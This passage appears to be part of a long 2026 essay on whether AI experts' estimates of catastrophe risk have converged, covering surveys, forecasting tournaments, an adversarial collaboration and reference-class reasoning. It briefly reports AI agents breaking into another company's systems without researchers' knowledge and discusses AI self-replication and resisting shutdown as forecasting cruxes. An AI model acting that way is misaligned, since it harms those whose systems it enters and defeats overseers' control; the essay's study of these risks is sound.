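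Something like this may have happened between 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least 10%, depending on the question. The later figure, 51%, is at the top of that range. With 1,489 respondents, sampling error could move it about two and a half points in either direction, so we can't conclude from the later survey that most such researchers would give 10% or more.

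If every researcher had doubled their odds, the high estimates would have risen by many percentage points, raising the mean substantially. Doubling the odds for the five invented experts from the first section, whose estimates range from 0.1% to 60%, would raise their median from 5% to 9.5% and their mean from 17.2% to 24.0%. But the researchers' actual mean rose by only about two points, so either low estimates went up while high ones stayed where they were, which would count as convergence, or much of the jump in the median comes from rounding.

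Even a clear rise would not show that individual experts had become more worried. AI Impacts wrote to 1,634 authors in 2016, so at most about 8% of those it invited in 2024 could have been on the first list. The field had grown enormously, and the newcomers joined when people were already discussing extinction from AI in newspapers. They may have arrived with higher estimates than established researchers, whose own estimates may not have changed. Alternatively, established researchers could have become much more worried while calmer newcomers hid the change in the overall results.

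The falling response rate makes this harder to sort out. In 2023 the survey team found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. But it could compare them only on known characteristics, such as where they worked, and didn't know what those who hadn't replied thought about extinction.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports quartiles from a December 2024 survey that matches the AI Impacts one. A quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That slightly overstates the disagreement, since half of the answers lie between those figures, but the odds at 25% are 33 times the odds at 1%. In log-odds the gap is 3.5, as wide as the one between the two toxicologists who started at 2% and 40%.

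In 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. That range can't be compared directly with this one, which covers only the middle half of answers, so the two don't show whether researchers had moved closer together.

### A panel that asks the same people again

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the problem of changing respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute has run it since mid-2025 with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first wave, the institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (a "technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

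The institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

Shared evidence should have roughly this effect, but the averages hide differences between participants. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. They had all lived through the same nine months of AI news, yet some came away expecting much less from the technology. Part of this is probably noise, because people seldom give the same answer to a hard question twice. Participants may also have disagreed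 about what the news meant, like the two engineers with the failed pump.

The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, which is one sign that individual experts moved closer together. But a technology can transform society for better or worse, so two experts who both expect level 10 may disagree completely about the danger.

The institute asked about the danger itself in late spring 2026. It defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. The median answers appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article:

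| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' odds | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The two groups are closer here than in Kauk's account, where they differ by roughly a factor of ten on existential risk. This does not show that they have converged, because extinction is a much more extreme event than the death of a tenth of humanity, and different experts may have answered. To measure a change, the institute would have to ask the same people the same question again.

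When the institute told participants to assume that AI would progress rapidly, both groups' probabilities roughly doubled. This suggests that estimates of the danger differ partly because people expect AI to progress at different speeds. An expert who becomes convinced that progress is fast therefore has a reason to worry more, even without learning anything new about what AI systems might do.

The definition of catastrophe matters at least as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts completed three rounds and judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses,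 as catastrophic. The median expert on the institute's panel gave 0.3% for roughly the same period, but that was the chance of a tenth of humanity dying, about 800 million people, so an expert could give both answers without contradiction.

A Delphi study is also a poor test of whether evidence leads experts to agree. Their answers may move closer between rounds because they found one another's reasons convincing or because they disliked being outliers.

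### Risk and arrival dates

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability moved separately from their estimates of its danger, although newspapers often report the two together as though one followed from the other. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task came 12 years closer, while the median risk estimate stayed at 5%. Over the next year, the date moved by only 5 years, but the median risk estimate rose to 10%.

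The dates depend heavily on the question. In 2024, some researchers estimated an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is arguably a bundle of tasks, so the second date should not be 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the difference. This unexplained gap makes it hard to conclude much from a five-year shift on either question.

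The Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. The institute also reports a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates describe a typical expert's uncertainty rather than disagreement among experts, who could all give the same range.

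The wording about what "most panelists would agree" also matters. On another question, the Forecasting Research Institute had presented forecasts of what panelists would say in 2030 as ordinary probabilities. After criticism on an online forum, it corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely resembles the "rapid" scenario, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

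Some forecasts of what AI can do can already be checked against results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the 2026 survey opened on April 20, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added an Anthropic model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress that the experts had expected in eight months had appeared in under three weeks. Experts can learn quickly from results like this because they find out within months who was wrong, but no such result is available for forecasts of extinction.

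AI experts do not agree closely even where feedback is good. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a question from the 2025 panel on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. The upper quartile of the experts' answers was 81% and the lower quartile was 30%. This gap of 51 percentage points is about twice the gap between the quartiles on extinction in the 2024 survey. Whether experts are more divided about AI's danger or its ability depends on the scale, however, because in log-odds the gap is larger on extinction, where the odds differ by a factor of about 33, than on the mathematics question, where they differ by a factor of about 10.

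Two well-known forecasts of when general AI will arrive moved in opposite directions. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, the median date for the first general AI system went from about 2031 in early 2025 to October 2032 in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small research group called the AI Futures Project, moved his dates later during 2025. But in April 2026 he and his colleagues moved them earlier, partly because the length of task that AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed.

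These forecasters may disagree less than they seem to. The Metaculus question is about a system that can, among other things, pass a long conversational test and assemble a model car. The AI Futures Project looks mainly at when AI will be able to do all the programming in AI research. Someone who became more optimistic about software and more pessimistic about robots could have made both revisions.

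### What experts concluded from the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without the researchers' knowledge, and other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both the company and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives. Many prominent researchers then made public statements.

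Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50% (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Geoffrey Hinton said, in effect, that a 10% chance within a decade was not unreasonable, but also told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). His earlier estimate of 10–20% gave no time frame, so comparing the two doesn't show whether he has become more worried.

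Those who wanted a slower pace disagreed on how to achieve it. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Irving thought this was too weak. He argued that the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's cooperation and could simply stop, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* ("There is a chance of human extinction, says a former researcher at big AI labs").

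*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,386 AI company employees, made a milder request. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories wanted the option of slowing down because of how fast AI might soon improve itself. Signatures like these do not measure the spread of opinion.

Collections of warnings don't show how experts' estimates have moved either, because an editor who looks for worried experts will find them in any year. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered nine warnings within two days of Coxon's announcement. SMARTmania notes a similar problem with interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with current and former AI company staff, including Irving and Nanda. Palisade found people through its own contacts and acknowledges that its sample includes a disproportionate number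 of safety researchers.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, changed his mind more clearly. In September he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November he thought there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports this warning and Kokotajlo's view that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, would come in 2027 "after all". It describes the six-month warning as an outlier even among people who fear AI most, but adds that some previously more sceptical observers have partly changed their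 view.

Most of these revisions concern timing. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) likewise reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as the following year. Someone can bring a date forward by five years without changing their estimate of how likely a fatal outcome is. But the institute's forecasters doubled their probabilities when told to assume rapid progress, which suggests that timing and risk are connected for many people.

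The incidents also seem to have mattered less in November than a report on the speed of research. On November 5, four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic replied that the report was "missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is herself alarmed, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence.

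This case fits neither theory of expert opinion well. Only people with access to Anthropic's data have seen this evidence, so the dispute is not expert dissent in the strict sense. A sceptic outside the company has to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. The people who were most alarmed are also not independent of one another. Mother Jones describes a small circle of organizations and mentions that Christiano and Cotra are married, so agreement among the most alarmed is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be.

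Other experts did not think the recent results justified such alarm. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses systems that can rewrite parts of themselves, including the parts they use to make further changes. It argues that such results do not by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, was more concerned that only organizations able to pay for the best models would benefit from them.

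### Has the spread narrowed?

A poll by Cybernews, a technology news site, gives some idea of opinion beyond the people making public warnings. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* ("Does AI threaten humanity?") reports that just over four in ten of the 103 AI researchers questioned between October 1 and 9 gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. In the AI Impacts survey, completed long before the incidents, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. The samples and questions differ too much to show that researchers became less worried, but the figures don't support the idea that the whole field became more alarmed in 2026.

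Opinion on policy, however, may have shifted towards slowing down. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose slower, 34% faster and 29% the current pace. Support for "much slower" had grown from 5% to 9% since 2023. In the later Cybernews poll, almost 40% wanted to slow the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace. If more researchers do now favour slowing down, they may have changed their minds without raising their estimates of catastrophe, for instance because they have lost confidence in how companies test their models.

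The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of AI causing human extinction, or a comparable loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* ("Researchers are split over the risk of a possible AI catastrophe") describes three camps. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others considered the risk low and the evidence very weak. A third group refused to give a figure because too little is known.

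The median, the interquartile range and every other measure of spread discussed so far leave out people who refused to give a number, though their disagreement with a professor who says 70% is about as deep as any in the poll. If more researchers decided that the question had no answer, the remaining estimates could converge while the field became more divided about whether to estimate at all.

The existing data do not establish whether experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe have spread out or converged since 2016. The full range is uninformative because answers already ran from 0% to 100% in 2023 and could not widen further. The narrower measures of spread cover different people and years and use different definitions. The shrinking gap between experts and superforecasters on AI's impact is the best evidence of convergence, but the question does not distinguish harmful from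 beneficial impact. The best evidence of divergence is the alarm of a few prominent people whose estimates were already high.

The Forecasting Research Institute is in the best position to find out whether the July incidents changed experts' estimates. Its panelists gave their probabilities of catastrophe shortly before the incidents, so it could ask them the same question again and compare each person's two answers. This would show how many had become more worried, and whether people with low initial estimates had moved further than those with high ones.

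## What happens when AI experts try to settle their differences

People who answer surveys about AI risk seldom have to defend their estimates to someone who disagrees. They have also read different things, so two answers may differ only because one person knows an argument the other hasn't heard. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to rule this out by giving worried and unworried people weeks or months to work through each other's reasons together, but neither attempt brought the two sides much closer.

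### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts, including well-published AI researchers, graduate students trained in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce good estimates.

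Participants argued in teams and went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. They could not reward anyone for correctly forecasting extinction in 2100, but they could immediately check participants' predictions of one another's forecasts.

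The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. For extinction from any cause, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Experts were more pessimistic about every danger, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI.

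Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people were seeking evidence for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where no result could prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most convinced of AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the long term but not about the short term. These participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

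The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias. Someone who honestly expects the danger to come from systems far beyond those of 2022 would show the same pattern, with ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The mistake about other people's forecasts is harder to excuse, because the organisers could measure those forecasts. But a person can misjudge what opponents think and still weigh the evidence fairly.

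Several readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely seen the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another wrote that people commented less as the months went by.

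### Whose forecasts came true

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. These questions included four on benchmarks of AI progress: language models' scores on three tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

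| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better on all four, although they too had thought each result unlikely. Someone undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress could treat the last column as likelihood ratios. Multiplying the four gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the results were independent. All four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

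The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster change than superforecasters did, so their better record on the AI benchmarks may partly come from a general tendency to expect rapid technological change.

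Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. This partly reflects the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy so far with their estimates of the risks by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero. Neither camp can therefore claim that better forecasters share its view of extinction, though 38 questions of this kind may not be a sensitive enough test to detect a modest link. Superforecasters do have a narrower reason to reconsider, because they underestimated the speed of progress on the four AI benchmarks. The institute's 2026 panel roughly doubled its estimates of the risk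 of catastrophe when told to assume rapid progress.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project, partly to answer the tournament's critics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call it an adversarial collaboration. In this method, opponents work together under neutral moderators, show that they can describe each other's views fairly, and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

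The organisers chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. Each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that paid for the project, suggested the first candidates. Participants received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week.

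Before the discussions began, the sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. They could also question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's view. The rest of the debate took place on a private forum. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

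The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Question | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) | Concerned group's odds divided by sceptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% | 333 |
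| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 0.8 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

The gap on the main question fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and in log-odds from 5.8 to 5.3. The groups converged somewhat, but little of this came from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had been reassured by how governments and the public were reacting to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and one gave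 no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

The organisers gave extra reading and expert sessions only to the sceptics, so the project was a stronger test of whether sceptics can be persuaded than of whether worried people can be reassured. The organisers had also picked eleven sceptics who had kept low estimates through months of argument in the tournament, and who may therefore be harder to persuade than sceptics in general.

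Rosenberg and colleagues argue that misunderstanding was not the main problem. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. For example, sceptics could explain that developers have commercial reasons to be careless, and concerned participants could explain that killing everyone is extremely hard even for something that can kill a great many people.

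A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed, however, that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the group's argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics themselves relied on the mirror image of that argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong. The choice between the two can greatly change the estimated risk. To take invented numbers, if a catastrophe needs five independent failures, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival needs five independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 67%. Only one concerned participant is quoted as making the argument, but a person can list an opponent's main points correctly and still miss the structure behind them.

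The sceptics did not find their own estimates comforting. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. Some people in the two camps may have been much closer on what to do than their estimates suggest.

### Questions that would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. They and the organisers thought of about 250. The organisers turned the 33 most promising into precise questions, spending about ten minutes of participants' time on each, and developed four for participants to work on for about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated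 the implied probability of catastrophe if it did not happen.

They could do this because today's estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event that would lower it to 6.2%. If the event does not happen, her estimate must rise to 29.7%, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

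One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said they would worry more if this happened, and concerned participants said they would worry less if several more years passed without it. Averaged over both possible answers, the typical pair's disagreement should narrow from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

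That looks like a very small share, but arithmetic limits how large it could be. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. People with very low estimates must therefore expect to change them very little. The organisers also asked about one question at a time, so nobody knows how far several surprises together would move either group's estimates. Events in the seven decades after 2030 will also matter.

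The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were about alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about new lethal technologies and AI systems that had actually sought power in harmful ways. Progress on many AI abilities and AI's effect on the economy in the next few years were weak cruxes for both groups, though people often argue about them. A government that funded research on the concerned group's questions could therefore get good results without changing the sceptics' minds.

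In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was closer to what the sceptics had asked for, because it happened to a real company rather than in a thought experiment. It does not settle the METR question, which requires an ability to replicate and to escape shutdown, but it would be a good reason to ask the same 22 people again.

Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly meant that if peers whose judgement they trusted had changed their minds, some surprising evidence must have appeared. People may also follow their friends. In either case, the eleven estimates in each camp are not independent.

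### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Unlike the sceptics in the collaboration, many AI researchers have not done a lot of reading. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, after emailing about 1,090. Two-thirds were academics. Roughly ten were safety researchers, most of whom he recruited through a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded his study.

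Field found that certain beliefs tended to go together. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They agreed that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Field calls these two worldviews, but he derived them from correlations between answers, some as low as 0.25. Such correlations show that the beliefs are linked, but not that researchers fall into two separate camps with few people in between. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least one in five must have agreed with both.

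Field also asked about technical terms. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was starker for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well, 15% thought people could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

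Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Causation could just as plausibly run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to learn the vocabulary and to choose safety as a career. His recruitment makes this problem worse. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and the 15% of them who believed in the off switch were about four people. If all ten or so safety researchers were among the 25 and none of them believed in it, those four would be roughly 27% of the other 15, and more than a third of the gap between 15% and 41% would disappear. People already interested in AI safety were probably also more willing to answer the survey.

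The survey included an experiment that avoids self-selection. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after reading it. Three were warnings about dangerous technology by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested the effect of five minutes of reading, which is very different from knowing a field.

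Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent much longer on the arguments, reading and debating for a median of 80 hours. Some named instrumental convergence among their opponents' best arguments, but the group's median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Together, the two studies suggest that teaching the standard arguments is unlikely to turn most determined sceptics into worried experts. Researchers who have never thought about the subject might respond differently, but neither study tested them for long.

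### Why the disagreement lasts

Different time horizons have the clearest support in the data as an explanation for the disagreement. Both groups in the collaboration expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work before 2100. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. They put the probability of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years at 40% and 30% respectively.

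This last question covered a longer period than the main one and also counted milder outcomes, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery. The question about AI killing 60% of humanity helps to separate the effects of these two changes, because it relaxed the definition of disaster but kept the deadline of 2100. The two groups still gave probabilities of 32% and 1%. Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from the extra nine centuries, though the 60% question did not cover misery. The sceptics expect AI to be better than people at almost everything by 2100 but not to be in charge for another 350 years, and this delay remains unexplained. Some said that AI would also need physical abilities, and that people would keep a long tail of tasks.

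The groups' dates reflect different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. At the end of the project, the two groups' odds differed by a factor of 208. Even if both sides read the evidence alike, a sceptic would need more than two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, to reach the concerned group's 20%. By then, the same findings would have moved a concerned participant from 20% to 98%.

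The camps also seem to read evidence differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. If the answer is yes, a worried person may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless case that technically meets the definition. They offer this only as a possibility, but their method could test it. A sceptic whose estimate would rise from 1% to 3.4% after some event is giving that event a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, and the organisers could compare the two camps' ratios for each question.

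Personal distrust explains less of the disagreement. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied. The sceptics instead distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning and wanted demonstrations. One reader of the institute's summary replied that worried people have to argue this way, because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why it will happen. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that this one's failure to persuade proven forecasters is a bad sign. Both points are fair, and more discussion would not settle the question.

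Experts in other fields can be stubborn in this way too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had worked with their opponents in other disputes. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up their original theory, even when they could run experiments together.

The institute's 2026 panel partly challenges the picture of two fixed camps. Its experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was only about twice its superforecasters', compared with about six times in the earlier tournament. The gap was smaller because the experts' median was 5% rather than 12%, while the superforecasters' had hardly changed. But different people answered, so the gap may have shrunk only because the newer panel recruited experts who were less worried.

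Most of the collaboration's questions, and another set from the tournament, will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The answers will show which side is better at forecasting AI five to eight years ahead. The institute leaves open how far anyone should then trust that side's forecasts for 2100.

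## Where both theories fail when there are few precedents

Beck's theory and the convergence theorems make different predictions about how experts will respond to new evidence of a hazard, but both assume that evidence will arrive. Most of the hazards in *Risk Society* gave experts something to examine. Chemists could find pesticide in breast milk, foresters could count dying trees, and engineers could inspect the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. The theorems also require a long run of observations that everyone interprets in much the same way. Before a first catastrophe from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, experts would have no such evidence of it to examine and no long run of observations.

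Beck partly foresaw the problem. In the Seoul lecture he defined risk as "anticipated catastrophe", so his later theory does not require victims. He also remarked on the irony of having to control something without knowing whether it exists. But the fears he describes came from things people had seen or measured. He thought people came to expect terrorism anywhere because they had watched the World Trade Center collapse. Voters who worried about climate change had little direct experience of it, but they could rely on scientists who had measured the warming.

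### Choosing a reference class

To estimate a driver's chance of a crash, an insurer looks at how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases used to calculate the frequency. The insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, but the choice does not matter much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest it might change the estimate by 20%. For an AI catastrophe, the choice of reference class can change the estimate by a factor of several hundred.

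*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for estimating the chance that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough, and some of its figures conflict, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class.

One class is past technologies. People have invented many things that looked threatening, and none has caused human extinction. A clean record does not prove that the risk is zero, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that in effect adds half an extinction and half a safe invention to the record. After n inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next one is:

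0.5 / (n + 1)

An analyst gets 6.3% by grouping past inventions into seven broad categories and 0.6% by counting 80 separate inventions, which almost exactly matches the two ends of Freitas-Groff's own range. The record is also less reassuring than it looks, because if an invention had caused extinction, nobody would be alive to count it.

Another class is species that met a more capable one. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If AI would be to people as people were to mammoths, the estimate is 50%. However, humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average is 6.25% over all eight and 0.11% over about 450 species of primate. The estimates differ only because the definition of a "more capable species" changes. Joe Carlsmith (2021) points out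 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

Freitas-Groff has no class for software failures, which might seem the most natural one. The nearest are incidents with existing AI systems and defects in consumer products. For AI incidents, he extrapolates from the "critical" ones on record to one that kills eight billion people, and gets a probability of at most about 0.1% over fifty years. He calls the fit tenuous. For products such as cars, drugs and meat, the weighted average rate of serious defects is 2.3%. To get a risk of extinction from that rate, an analyst would still have to multiply it by the chance that a serious defect in AI kills everyone, which is what experts disagree about.

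| Reference class | What the analyst counts | Estimated chance of extinction |
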